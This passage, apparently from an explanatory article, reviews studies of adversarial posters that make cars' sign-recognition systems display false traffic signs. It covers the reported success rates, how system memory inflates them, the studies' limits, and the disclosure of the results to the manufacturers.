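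The team placed the posters in front of the car or to one side and drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon. A passenger in the back watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a false sign from one run could not count again in the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

This is much better than the 6.67% for hiding, but memory could account for a large part of the difference. With five independent segments, a pattern needs a success rate of only about 50% in each to reach 97% at system level, so the result doesn't mean that the posters fooled the cars' detectors in nearly every frame. It is also unclear how much the design by Ma and colleagues contributed, because they did not run older appearing attacks on the same cars. In digital tests, their design transferred far better than Zhao's, averaging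 82.7% success across eight detectors, compared with 17.0%.

They also predict that memory would raise the success of their stop-sign poster at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% at system level, but they tested the cars only in daylight. In the car tests, the team recorded what the displays showed, not whether the cars braked. They name the small number of cars and sign types as the study's main limits.

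Both teams withheld the brands of the vulnerable cars. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about their results and agreed to keep the models anonymous. They quote no reply from the manufacturers, so their paper doesn't show whether C2's stop-sign function has changed since the tests.
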